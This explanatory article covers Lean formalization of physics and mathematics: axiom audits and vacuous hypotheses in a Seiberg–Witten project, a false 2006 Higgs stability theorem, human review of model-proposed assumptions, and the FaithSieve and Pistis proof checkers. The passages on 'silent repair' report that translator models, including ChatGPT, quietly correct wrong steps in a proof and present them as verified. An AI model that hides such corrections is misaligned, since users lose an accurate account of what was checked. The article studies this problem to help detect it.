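Seiberg and Witten assumed that there were exactly two singular points. Douglas's Lean code proves this for theories that come from a broad class of curves. Precise versions of H2 and H3 imply that the number of points is 12m − 10 for some positive whole number m, so it could be 2, 14, 26 and so on. H7 limits how complicated the curve can be, which leaves only 2. H7 alone would still allow four points.

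Unlike a consistency certificate from DualityCert, these proofs establish the conclusions themselves, for anyone who accepts the assumptions.

### What "#print axioms" reports

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems that its proof uses. The list for each of Douglas's main theorems contains three logical axioms built into Lean. The table shows any other axioms in each list.

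| Theorem | Other axioms in the printed list |
|---|---|
| The SU(2) coupling is unique up to the choice of electric charge | Two facts about how λ maps complex numbers |
| An explicit SU(2) coupling exists | Jacobi's inversion theorem for elliptic integrals |
| There are exactly two singular points | None |
| The SU(N) solution is unique up to duality | One axiom about the geometry of the SU(N) curves |

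The SU(2) theorems use results that were proved long ago but are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Douglas keeps five such results as axioms, including two identities that other parts of the code need.

None of the physical hypotheses appears in these lists. Suppose, for example, that a physicist wants to prove in Lean that a ball dropped from height h lands with speed √(2gh). If the physicist declares conservation of energy as an axiom, the printed list includes it. If the theorem instead reads "if energy is conserved, the ball lands with speed √(2gh)", the list doesn't mention energy, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement. The theorem is then true whether or not energy is conserved.

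Douglas treats all the physics in the second way. This limits the damage from a bad assumption, because a false hypothesis affects only the theorems that state it, whereas contradictory axioms would let Lean prove anything. However, someone who read only the printed list might conclude that the solution needs no physics. Douglas's introduction encourages this mistake by describing the command as showing which physical inputs a result depends on. To find those inputs, a reader has to check the theorem's statement and look up the definitions in it. In the uniqueness theorem, the physics is in a single term, `SameSWMonodromy`, whose definition requires both couplings to satisfy the formula for λ(τ(u)).

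A short list of axioms can also hide a large assumption. The SU(N) theorem depends on only one axiom beyond Lean's own, but that axiom includes the theorem's conclusion under the same conditions, so the proof just applies the axiom. Douglas calls this part of the project a skeleton and leaves the missing geometry to future work.

The list is still useful for detecting changes. Douglas stores a copy and has a script compare it with the current code. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a similar safeguard, which tests the axioms behind all 56 declarations in a formalization of a game theory result. According to *seiberg-witten*, the Reservoir page for Douglas's code, an independent replay of the main proofs on July 7, 2026 confirmed that they had no missing steps and used only the listed axioms.

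A flaw in the kernel could undermine such a replay. Three weeks later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel flaw that would have let malicious code prove any statement, even when the replay tool checked it. The flaw gives little reason to doubt Douglas's theorems, because exploiting it took deliberate effort.

### Vacuous hypotheses

Lean will accept a hypothesis that is always true, even if its author meant it to express substantial physics. Douglas calls such a hypothesis vacuous. If H6 were vacuous, a proof that the Seiberg–Witten solution satisfies H6 would establish nothing about the solution's behaviour at weak coupling.

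An early version of H6 had exactly this fault. For SU(2), it required that

F(a) = F₀(a) + c₁(a)Λ⁴ + c₂(a)Λ⁸ + …,

where F₀ is the known part and the other terms are instanton corrections. In the physical theory, the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on do not depend on Λ. But the definition dealt with one fixed value of Λ, so it could not express this, and it allowed any smooth functions as coefficients. For any F at all, someone could set

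c₁ = (F − F₀)/Λ⁴

and make the other coefficients zero. If the correct F had an extra term sin a, for instance, c₁ would simply absorb it.

Douglas repaired H6 with a rule about how the coefficients change when a is multiplied by a nonzero number t:

cₖ(ta) = t²⁻⁴ᵏ cₖ(a).

The rule expresses the coefficients' independence from Λ as a condition at a single Λ. It forces c₁ to be a constant times 1/a² and c₂ to be a constant times 1/a⁶, so sin a no longer fits.

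The repaired definition, as printed in the paper's appendix, is too strict because it also requires each coefficient to be differentiable for every complex a, including a = 0, where 1/a² is infinite. Only coefficients that are zero everywhere can meet both requirements, so this version of H6 rules out all instanton corrections, including those in the actual solution. Douglas does not mention the problem. It doesn't affect the SU(2) uniqueness theorem, which uses only the general behaviour at large u from H6.

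Douglas found several other hypotheses that were too weak or too strong. H3 originally required only that a transformation exist, and one could always be written down, so H3 was true by definition. A version of H5 was too strong because it required a symmetry to have order four on u, meaning that it takes four applications to return u to its starting value. Physicists often say that for SU(2) a symmetry of order four acts on the states, and it does have order four on the scalar field φ, which it multiplies by i. But u is proportional to φ², so the symmetry changes u to −u and a second application restores it. No symmetry could satisfy that version of H5, so any theorem that assumed it would be true whatever its conclusion.

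An even earlier version treated a, a_D and τ as functions with one value for each u. A review found that τ would then have to be constant, which describes a theory without interactions. The corrected version allows the values to change when u goes around a singular point, as H3 requires.

To find vacuous hypotheses, Douglas recommends looking at each place where a hypothesis requires something to exist. If one can construct the required object from the function that the hypothesis is meant to restrict, as with c₁, the hypothesis restricts nothing.

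A specific example can show that a definition is not empty. Douglas did this for Argyres–Douglas points, which he and Philip Argyres discovered in the 1990s. At these points, two particles become massless together even though no choice of convention makes both of them purely electric. The SU(2) theory above has none, because its monopole and dyon become massless at different values of u. With one added flavour of quark of mass m, the curve becomes

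y² = (x² − u)² − Λ³(x − m).

At u = ¾Λ² and m = −¾Λ, the right-hand side equals (x + ½Λ)³(x − 3Λ/2). Three of its four roots coincide, which indicates such a point. Lean verifies the factorization and a proof that the definition has an instance. However, the functions a and a_D in that instance are artificial. Douglas's definition of a theory with quarks accepts them, so it doesn't yet identify the real theory, as he acknowledges.

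### Numerical checks and reviews

Douglas also tested the mathematical assumptions numerically, with software that shares no code with the Lean project. He ran 278 checks, each to 30–40 digits. One of the axioms concerns three functions of τ known as theta functions:

θ₃⁴ = θ₂⁴ + θ₄⁴.

At τ = i, they are simple to evaluate by hand. Let q = e^(−π), or about 0.0432. Then

θ₃ = 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + … ≈ 1.08643

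and θ₂ and θ₄ are both about 0.91358. The fourth powers are 1.3932, 0.6966 and 0.6966, so the identity holds to this precision. Since λ is θ₂⁴/θ₃⁴, its value at τ = i is 1/2, as in the example at u = 3Λ².

The checks also helped determine the formula for λ(τ(u)). Douglas calculated the integrals around the torus numerically and compared them with six candidate formulas instead of taking one from the literature. The comparison twice revealed a mistake in the checking software.

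Even a long series of successful checks did not guarantee that an axiom was suitable. A proposed set of axioms about elliptic integrals passed 62 checks at 40 digits, and Douglas still rejected it after a language model reviewed the statements and found three gaps:

- One axiom provided a suitable value at each point, but not a single smooth function that connected the values.
- The axioms left out some limits at the boundary.
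- One axiom did not specify which transformation belonged to which singular point.

Square roots illustrate the first gap. Every nonzero complex number has one, and a program can confirm this at any number of points. But if we start with √1 = 1 and follow the root continuously once around zero, we return to 1 with a root of −1, so no single continuous function gives a square root of every nonzero complex number. Each numerical check tests a value at one point, so it can't show whether the values fit together in the way a proof requires. Douglas corrected the statements and had them reviewed again before he adopted them.

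In another case, a matrix of the wrong type had every property the proofs used, but did not describe the behaviour around a singular point. Douglas added the missing property as a proved lemma and a numerical check. He concluded that a definition should specify what makes an object the right kind, not only the properties that later proofs use.

Most of this work tests the mathematics and the wording, not the physics. Physicists believe the physical hypotheses mainly because calculations at weak coupling, the sum over instantons, and the integrals around the torus all give the same F. Some hypotheses may eventually become theorems. For example, supersymmetry implies that a certain matrix has eigenvalues M + |Z| and M − |Z|, where M is a particle's mass and Z is nₑa + nₘa_D. The matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so M is at least |Z|. This is the lower bound on mass behind H2, and its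 proof needs only linear algebra, given the supersymmetry algebra.

Douglas used Claude heavily for the project's code and paper, and used Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to review both.

### A false theorem about two Higgs doublets

Formalization can also expose errors in human-written physics that others have accepted. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath reports finding one in a 2006 paper by Markos Maniatis and three co-authors. He was not looking for errors and had chosen the paper because it was a standard reference, seemed easy to formalize and was likely to be correct.

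He was adding its results to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean. According to Reservoir, Physlib combines two older projects, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. Its contributors start where an ordinary paper would and prove what follows, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. Someone may later derive the starting point from something more basic.

The Standard Model describes the Higgs field with a pair of complex numbers at each point in space, called a doublet. The two-Higgs-doublet model has two doublets, Φ₁ and Φ₂, and the potential V gives the energy for each choice of their values. If V can fall without limit, the model has no lowest-energy state. The aim of the 2006 paper was therefore to find a condition that guarantees stability, meaning that some number c satisfies V ≥ c for all values of the fields.

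The potential depends on the overall size of the fields, K₀ = |Φ₁|² + |Φ₂|², and on a vector k with three components and length at most 1. For convenience, k can be called the direction. In these variables,

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k),

where J₂ comes from the terms that are quadratic in the fields and J₄ from the quartic ones. Along a fixed direction, J₂ and J₄ are constants and V depends only on K₀, which can't be negative. There are three cases:

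- If J₄ is positive, V eventually rises. Its minimum is 0 if J₂ ≥ 0, and −J₂²/(4J₄) if J₂ is negative.
- If J₄ is zero, V is a straight line and has a lower limit only if J₂ ≥ 0.
- If J₄ is negative, V falls without limit.

The 2006 paper claimed that the potential V is stable exactly when, in every direction, either J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. This condition, which Tooby-Smith calls C, means only that V has a lower bound along each direction separately. Stability requires a single lower bound that holds for all directions.

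Tooby-Smith's counterexample is the potential

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴,

where Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product of the two doublets and Im takes its imaginary part. For this potential, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. The other components of k must then be zero, because the length of k is at most 1, so J₂ is zero too. Condition C therefore holds.

To see that the potential is unstable, take k = (cos s, −sin s, 0) for a small angle s. Then J₂ = −sin s and J₄ = (1 − cos s)². The minimum along this direction is

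−sin² s / (4(1 − cos s)²),

which is close to −1/s² when s is small.

| Angle s | J₂ | J₄ | K₀ at the minimum | Minimum of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.841 | 0.211 | 2.0 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −0.0998 | 0.0000250 | 2,000 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.0100 | 0.00000000250 | 2,000,000 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Any value | 0 |

Every direction has a finite minimum, whether or not it is in the table. But the minimum falls without limit as s approaches zero, so no single c can work. At s = 0, V is zero for every K₀, so checking only that case would not reveal the problem.

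A numerical test that only checks whether the minimum along each direction is finite would therefore pass this potential, however many directions it included. With 1,000 evenly spaced angles around the circle, the lowest minimum would be about −25,000, and with 10,000 angles about −2.5 million. A researcher could notice the problem by comparing the two results, because the lowest value keeps falling as the angles get closer together.

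The difference is hard to overlook in Lean, because a proof of stability has to provide c first and then show that it works for every direction, whereas condition C allows a different limit for each direction. Tooby-Smith's formal proof shows that for any proposed c, some values of the fields give V = −(|c| + 1), which is lower than c.

Tooby-Smith also proved a correct replacement. The potential is stable exactly when J₄ ≥ 0 for every k and there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. The second requirement keeps every minimum at or above −c. This test is harder to use than condition C because the same c must work for all directions, and he believes it is an open question whether a simpler test exists.

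### How much the error matters

Condition C is necessary for stability but not sufficient, and the 2006 paper's main theorem on stability is a reworking of it. The theorem is therefore false, although Tooby-Smith formalized only the failure of condition C. He does not expect the error to affect later research much, because it arises only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists also study only the quartic terms, and the paper's conclusions about those are unaffected. He does not think the error seriously affects the paper's results on symmetry breaking and particle masses either, but he did not formalize those results.

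*Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Фокус, reports that the researchers who wrote the 2006 paper agreed with the finding and said they would publish a correction.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization, but there is at least one earlier candidate. *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports that its authors used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to find an error in a physics paper. At least one later publication had repeated the error. The physics paper's authors acknowledged the error and found a way to restore their conclusions, and *Physical Review Letters* published an erratum. Paulson (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, identifies the paper as "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies" and says it has nearly a thousand citations.

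Tooby-Smith worries that physics papers contain many more such errors, because he found this one in one of the first papers anyone tried to formalize. Finding out how common they are would require formalizing many more papers, which is slow while little physics is available in Lean. In Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London estimates that the field would ideally need a million lines of formal physics. People might have to write the first part by hand before AI systems could take over.

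This discovery depended very little on AI. Tooby-Smith wrote and checked the formal statements without extensive help from models, which he sees as extra assurance that they mean what he intended. When a model writes the statements, someone else has to provide that assurance.

### Leaving the assumptions to people

In November 2026, Medvedev and colleagues proposed a division of labour for other sciences. A model suggests the assumptions it needs to answer a question and writes a Lean proof of the answer. Once Lean accepts the proof, a scientist reviews its assumptions and conclusion and either approves them or sends them back with comments.

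The researchers tried this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the four small questions described earlier. The agents worked separately and submitted between 2 and 43 versions to Lean for each question. In seven of the eight runs, the scientist had to review the work more than once before approving it.

One question concerns a box of 50 black and white balls. Someone has drawn ten balls without putting them back, and all ten were black. In similar boxes, black balls make up 75% of the total on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. What is the probability that the next ball is black? Both agents assumed that the number of black balls follows a beta-binomial distribution. The mean and standard deviation fix its two parameters at 21.3 and 7.1, and the answer is

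(21.3 + 10)/(21.3 + 7.1 + 10) = 313/384, or about 81.5%.

But the question doesn't specify the distribution. Suppose instead that every box has 32, 33, 42 or 43 black balls, with probabilities of 23.75%, 26.25%, 26.25% and 23.75%. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before, but the answer is now about 80.2%. Lean could verify either calculation, but only someone who knows about the boxes can say which distribution is reasonable.

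The choice of assumptions made a larger difference in the other tasks. Claude estimated that a cup of coffee takes about 22 minutes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C, while GPT estimated 30–32 minutes. They assumed different cups, and only GPT included the heat stored in the mug. Claude's central estimate of the number of fish in a lake was about 5,900, and GPT's was about 3,400. Claude's estimate ranged from about 2,800 to 17,000 depending on how easy it assumed the fish were to detect. The scientist approved all of these proofs, and the paper counts all the answers as correct.

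Lean also did not verify some of the numbers. GPT's proof established formulas for the fish population, but ordinary numerical software calculated the figure of 3,400 from them. In Claude's coffee proof, Lean verified only that the time was between 1,100 and 2,100 seconds, or about 18 to 35 minutes.

Medvedev and colleagues give several reasons for keeping people involved:

- Scientists leave many conventions unstated, such as units, significance thresholds and the way they took a sample. A program can't check a convention that nobody has written down. As the researchers joke, 40 plus 40 can make 100 in a gym, because the bar has a weight too.
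- Lean works from assumptions to conclusions, but much of science goes from observations to a general theory. No amount of data proves a theory in this sense unless someone adds an assumption, such as a probability model.
- Lean can't determine whether an assumption describes the real world. A model can propose one, but a scientist has to decide whether to accept it.

The approach requires the scientist to understand both the subject and Lean. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that databases of expert-approved assumptions could reduce the scientist's work. They have not measured how often a reviewer would accept a bad assumption. Douglas's experience with H6 suggests this could happen easily, because the vacuous version looked reasonable and survived several rounds of revision.

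*AI and Chiral Fermions*, another post on Woit's blog, describes a much larger argument, in a 123-page paper that Nathaniel Craig released in October 2026 while visiting OpenAI. The paper extends a method for defining theories like the Standard Model on a lattice of points instead of continuous space. Craig proposed the strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof after several rounds of revision with him and outside experts. Craig and his colleagues proposed tests, including verification in Lean, but Astra carried them out and wrote some of the documents describing them. A reader who relies on those tests still needs to know whether the Lean statements match those in the paper.

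## Checking a written proof step by step

When a model translates a written proof into Lean, the translation may differ from the original. Two systems published in August 2026 translate a proof one step at a time and test whether each translation is faithful to the original step. FaithSieve grades proofs written by language models, and Pistis formalizes the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*.

### A wrong step and its translations

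Suppose that a model has to prove that, for real numbers x and y, x² = y² implies x⁴ = y⁴. It writes:

Since x² = y², we have x = y. Raising both sides to the fourth power gives x⁴ = y⁴.

The theorem is true, but the first step of the proof is wrong because numbers with equal squares need not be equal. For example, x = 1 and y = −1 have the same square. Whether a verifier finds the error depends on the statement the translator gives to Lean.

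| Statement about real x and y | Result in Lean | Consequence for the step "x = y" |
|---|---|---|
| x² = y² implies x = y | Refuted by x = 1, y = −1 | The step is wrong |
| If x and y are positive, x² = y² implies x = y | Provable | None, because of the added assumption |
| x² = y² implies x = y or x = −y | Provable | None, because the conclusion is weaker |
| x = y implies x² = y² | Provable | None, because the implication is reversed |
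| x² = y² implies x⁴ = y⁴ | Provable | None, because this is the whole theorem |

With the added assumption, x + y is positive. Since (x − y)(x + y) = 0, x = y, and Lean accepts the proof. The audit report would then list a wrong step as verified. This is silent repair, in which the translator corrects a mistake without reporting it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes similar faults in miniF2F, the collection of competition problems on which Zhou and colleagues tested Delta Prover. Some of the collection's formal statements include helpful extra assumptions, or cover only non-negative numbers where the original problem covers all real numbers.

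Leaving out an assumption causes the opposite mistake. If the proof had already established that x and y are positive, the step would be correct, but a translation without that fact would wrongly refute it. The translator therefore has to include exactly the assumptions available at that point in the proof.

Proving the whole theorem doesn't validate the written proof either. Lean can get from x² = y² to x⁴ = y⁴ by squaring both sides, without using the written proof's invalid step, x = y. This proof is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but not for someone who wants to grade the argument or use x = y again later. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives examples of this with ChatGPT. In one, a user supplied a proof with the wrong multiplicities for a polynomial's roots and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the multiplicities and returned a valid Lean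 proof, so the user's mistake disappeared. In another, it translated a correct proof into a completely different one.

### How FaithSieve splits a proof

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a program that receives a problem and a numbered proof. It returns either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. One of their cases concerns a quadratic function f(x) = ax² + bx + c with f(−2) = 20, f(1) = 14 and c/a = 8. The written proof concludes that a = 4/3. It contains these inferences:

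1. From f(−2) = 20, 4a − 2b + c = 20.
2. From f(1) = 14, a + b + c = 14.
3. From c/a = 8, c = 8a.
4. By substitution, 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14.
5. Therefore a = 4/3.

FaithSieve first has a language model split every numbered step into substeps, with one inference each where possible. The prompt requires the model to leave mistakes uncorrected and to keep all equations, constants and decisive words such as "only", "all", "unique" and "least". For example, dropping "only" could turn the false claim "2 is the only solution of x² = 4" into the true claim "2 is a solution of x² = 4". The model must also state the scope of each substep, because a claim such as "m + 1 is even" is correct in a case where m is odd but may not be correct outside it.

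A repair-prevention check then looks for changes such as a dropped decisive word, a different constant, a missing scope, or a stronger or weaker claim. It also flags splits that make an inference look better justified than it was. These safeguards help but don't always work. Two experts audited 50 split proofs and agreed that 43 preserved the first error. In the other seven, the first error was lost before Lean was involved.

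Next, a model records the assumptions and the goal before and after each inference, and the difference gives the sub-claim to be tested. For the last inference in the quadratic proof, the sub-claim is that a = 4/3 follows from the earlier equations. If a proof divides into cases, the sub-claim is that the cases cover every possibility. If it replaces its goal with a new one, the sub-claim is that the new goal is sufficient for the old one. When an inference both introduces a fact and changes the goal, FaithSieve makes two sub-claims, so that nothing relies on the new fact until it has passed its own test.

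Formal checks take a lot of resources, so FaithSieve first has a model rate how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. It then concentrates on the earliest inference rated above 0.6 and up to six inferences before it. Across 350 olympiad-style proofs, it selected 1,720 of 5,458 inferences as candidates for formal checking. In a separate audit of 25 wrong proofs, the selection included the first error in 23.

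### Testing the translation before proving it

A SymPy-based program checks sub-claims that are pure arithmetic, such as 1² + 2² = 7. For each of the others, a model writes a Lean statement and revises it until it compiles. A model judge then compares the statement with the sub-claim before another part of the program tries to prove the statement.

The judge rates how well the Lean statement preserves each assumption and each part of the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages are S_prem for the assumptions and S_conc for the conclusion. The judge also rates five general qualities, including whether the objects are the same and whether implications point the right way. Their average is S_hol. The overall score is

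S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol.

If the score is too low, the model receives a description of the differences and revises the statement. Some faults, such as a reversed implication, lead to rejection even if the overall score is high.

This formula gives limited protection against added assumptions. The translation that makes x and y positive keeps everything in the original, and S_prem and S_conc average only over what the original contains, so both can be 1. The judge would have to notice the added assumption and lower another rating. If the judge gave 0.25 for preserving the objects and full marks for the other four qualities, S would still be 0.85.

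An audit of 135 Lean statements confirms that the judge misses many faults. Two experts considered 115 of the statements faithful and 20 unfaithful. The judge accepted 105 of the faithful statements and 13 of the unfaithful ones. Of those 13, five added or strengthened assumptions, six were vacuous or trivial, and five weakened the claim, with some overlap. Filtering with the judge raised the share of faithful statements from 85% to 89%.

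Once a statement has passed, a model tries to prove it in Lean. If the inference looked suspicious, the model instead tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. In the quadratic case, Lean verified that a cannot be 4/3 if the earlier equations hold. Adding twice the second equation in inference 4 to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The explanation by Wang and colleagues gives 4/5 because of an arithmetic slip. The slip is in the paper's prose, which Lean does not check, and it doesn't affect the formal result, which states only that a is not 4/3.

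To refute the step from x² = y² to x = y, the prover has to show that at least one pair satisfies x² = y² but not x = y. It can't instead prove that x² = y² implies x ≠ y, because that claim is false: x and y can both be 1.

FaithSieve marks each sub-claim as passed, refuted or inconclusive, then returns the earliest numbered step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a language model uses all the results to either accept the proof or name a risky step. A final grade of "correct" therefore doesn't mean Lean has verified every inference.

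### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer false passes

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university problems from six subjects. GPT-4o had written the proofs without being asked to make mistakes. Doctoral students in mathematics then marked each proof as correct or identified its first wrong step.

In the baseline, GPT-5.4 read the whole proof and answered at once. FaithSieve used the same model. In the table, exact accuracy requires giving the right verdict and, for a wrong proof, identifying the faulty step. A false alarm is a correct proof that the system rejects.

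| Problems | System | Exact accuracy | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3% | 33 of 153 (21.6%) | 8 of 197 (4.1%) |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 81.4% | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 8 of 197 (4.1%) |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 75.0% | 22 of 130 (16.9%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| University | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 9 of 130 (6.9%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |

FaithSieve more than halved the false alarms but did not reduce the false passes. A pass is therefore about as reliable as before. Of the olympiad proofs that GPT-5.4 accepted on its own, 94% were correct, compared with 95% with FaithSieve. For the university proofs, the share fell from 96% to 95%. FaithSieve's main benefits are that it sends back fewer correct proofs for unnecessary repair and locates errors more accurately. Even so, 43 of its 65 remaining mistakes on the olympiad set were wrong proofs that it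 rejected at the wrong step.

These gains require many more tokens. In a test of token use, FaithSieve used about 125,000 per problem, 137 times as many as GPT-5.4 alone. Extra judging without Lean helped much less. On the university problems, combining five separate judgments gave an exact accuracy of 76.0%, as did using two critics and an adjudicator. Another test used the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B on 200 reasoning problems from a different benchmark. With roughly the same number of tokens, a vote among 241 judgments reached 51.0% and FaithSieve reached 61.0%. All 241 judgments were identical on 90 of the problems, so voting could not correct any mistakes there.

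To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on the olympiad set.

| Version | Exact accuracy, GPT-5.4 | Exact accuracy, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FaithSieve | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Model alone | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Proof split into states, then one overall judgment | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Separate review of inferences, without formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Formal checks on whole steps instead of single inferences | 60.9% | 62.3% |
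| Faithfulness test disabled or loosened | 70.9% | 70.9% |

Splitting the proof accounts for most of the smaller model's improvement, whereas GPT-5.4 gained more from the formal checks. With GPT-5.4, formal evidence did more harm than good if it concerned whole steps or had not gone through the normal faithfulness test. The drop without the normal test is surprisingly large, given that the test missed 13 of 20 unfaithful statements in the audit. But the version without it also loosened a threshold for translation confidence, so the faithfulness test may not explain the whole drop.

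FaithSieve's accuracy also varied by subject: it was right on all 40 linear algebra problems but only 18 of the 30 in convex analysis. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so the results may differ for proofs by newer models.

### When Lean finds no proof

FaithSieve stops looking for a formal proof after ten minutes and records the sub-claim as inconclusive. It doesn't count this as evidence of an error, because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. The library may lack a definition or theorem, the model may write bad code, or the search may need more time.

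*LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to label steps for training other models, gives an example of a correct step labelled as an error. The theorem states that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. The written proof sets n = dk and uses the fact that x − y divides xᵏ − yᵏ, with x = 2ᵈ and y = 1. The program labelled the step a misapplied theorem because the Lean code referred to the library theorem in a form that the installed version didn't accept.

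*ProofGap* (2026) cites a study in which several models wrote many correct proofs in prose but almost no successful Lean proofs for the same problems. Invented library names were a main cause of the failures.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks students' linear algebra proofs in Lean and analysed 137 proofs that 23 students submitted in study sessions. Among faithfully translated steps, the tool rejected 94 of 95 wrong ones but also 40 of 1,020 correct ones, so about 30% of the steps it rejected were correct. Some of these correct steps followed an unusual strategy that the tool's collection of lemmas didn't cover, and others omitted the dimensions of a matrix, which a human reader would infer. Proofs averaged about eight steps, so a small error rate per step led the tool to report a wrong step in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs.

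A repair loop has to distinguish bad Lean code from bad mathematics, because they need different corrections. *Magenta* (2026) uses a model judge to decide whether to repair the code or send the problem back for new reasoning. Verifiers that work in prose have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model must expand a step into a more detailed derivation that follows the same reasoning. If it can't, the method treats the step as suspect, though this doesn't prove that the step is wrong.

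### Pistis and Euclid's proofs

In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set a stricter goal. Their system, Pistis, produces a Lean proof that follows the written one sentence by sentence. The theorem must already be stated in Lean, and the system uses axioms designed for Euclid's geometry.

Proposition 6 of Book I of Euclid's Elements shows why checking a written proof means following its own steps. The proposition states that if the angles at B and C in a triangle ABC are equal, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Lean accepts a short proof that reflects the triangle onto itself, but Euclid uses a different argument. He supposes that AB is longer than AC, marks a point D on AB so that DB equals AC, and joins D to C. Two sides of triangle DBC and the angle between them then equal those of triangle ACB, so the triangles are equal. But DBC is only a part of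 ACB, which is a contradiction.

Pistis begins by having a model divide Euclid's text into segments. Each segment contains one assertion and any assumptions that the text gives for it. In "if AB is unequal to AC then one of them is greater", the assumption is AB ≠ AC and the assertion is that AB > AC or AC > AB. The model translates both into Lean and leaves a placeholder for the proof. The result must meet five conditions:

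- The segments, put together in order, reproduce the whole written proof.
- Each segment makes a single assertion.
- Each assertion and assumption has a faithful translation.
- The assertions appear in the same order in Lean.
- Any earlier proposition that Euclid cites appears in Lean before the step that needs it.

Scripts check the text, the order and the citations. A human expert checks the other two conditions and sends mistakes back to the model. A language model could take the expert's place, but the quality might fall. The five conditions are necessary for a faithful proof but do not guarantee one, since they can't capture everything the author meant.

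Some sentences contain hidden reasoning. When Euclid writes "Let AB be greater", he assumes that the argument would be the same if AC were greater. Pistis makes this assumption explicit, and Lean requires a proof that the two cases are symmetrical.

### How Pistis fills in missing lemmas

After the translation, Pistis proves the steps in order. Each proof can use only the theorem's hypotheses, the steps already proved and any temporary assumption in force. An automatic solver first tries for 30 seconds. If it fails, a model proposes intermediate lemmas, and the program keeps them only if they pass two tests:

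- With the lemmas added, the solver can prove the step within 30 seconds.
- Everything that the lemmas assume is available at that point in the proof.

Pistis then treats each lemma the same way, splitting it further if necessary. The model can't change the translated steps or start a later step before finishing the current one.

In Proposition 6, the solver needs help with Euclid's sentence that the result is absurd. The lemmas include

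area(ADC) + area(DBC) = area(ACB)

and area(ADC) > 0. An earlier step established that area(DBC) = area(ACB). Together these would make area(ADC) both zero and positive, which proves the contradiction. The lemmas supply details that Euclid left out without replacing his argument.

### Verified, incomplete or refuted

A step is verified once Lean accepts a proof of it. If this doesn't happen, Pistis distinguishes a gap from a refutation.

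A gap is a missing piece of reasoning that doesn't make the proof contradictory. Pistis tries six automatic proof methods on each stated assumption. If all six fail, it marks a gap and tries to fill it later. In Books I to III, it marked 33 of 311 assumptions. Other gaps appear when the model does not complete a step. A human expert then decides whether the argument is incomplete or the model failed. Mao and colleagues identified 17 gaps this way, all in Book III. For example, a proposition about two lines crossing inside a circle covers the cases where both or neither pass through the centre, but not the case where only one does. Whether an omission is large enough to count as a gap is partly a matter of judgment.

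The researchers also found two wrong citations in the English edition. One is for a step that requires cutting a line in half, but it points to Proposition 9 of Book I, which explains how to cut an angle in half. The correct reference is Proposition 10.

Refuting a step requires a formal proof in Lean that either the axioms and hypotheses contradict the step or some figure satisfies the hypotheses but not the step. Such a figure is a counterexample, like the numbers 1 and −1 in the example with x² = y².

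One refuted proof, written by a language model, claimed that in an isosceles triangle the angle between the base and the extension of one of the equal sides is a right angle. Each base angle inside the triangle is always less than 90°, so the angle outside must be more than 90°. Lean verified that the claim is false.

The paper's formal definition of a refutation mentions only the axioms and the theorem's hypotheses. Applied literally, it would also refute Euclid's proof of Proposition 6. The hypotheses imply that AB = AC, which contradicts the sentence "Let AB be greater", but Euclid makes that assumption temporarily to reach a contradiction. A verifier has to include such temporary assumptions when it tests a step, just as FaithSieve has to preserve the scope of each inference.

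### How well Pistis works

Mao and colleagues used Pistis with Claude Opus 4.8 to formalize 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. They compared the results for Book I with LeanEuclid, an earlier formalization. Fourteen reviewers rated how closely the Lean proofs followed Euclid, without knowing the source of each proof. On a scale from 0 to 5, Pistis scored 4.52 and LeanEuclid 3.68. The reviewers preferred Pistis overall in 62% of comparisons. A model judge preferred Pistis for 26 of the 48 propositions in Book I, preferred LeanEuclid for 5 and called the other 17 ties.

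Another experiment tested the procedure for filling in lemmas. Given the same translated steps, Pistis completed all 15 selected propositions in each of three runs, while Opus 4.8 without the procedure and its tools completed 6 within the 12-hour limit. Each successful proof cost about $16 with Pistis and $29 without it. Lean checks the finished proofs of all 48 propositions in Book I in about 13 minutes, whereas LeanEuclid took more than seven hours and finished only 41.

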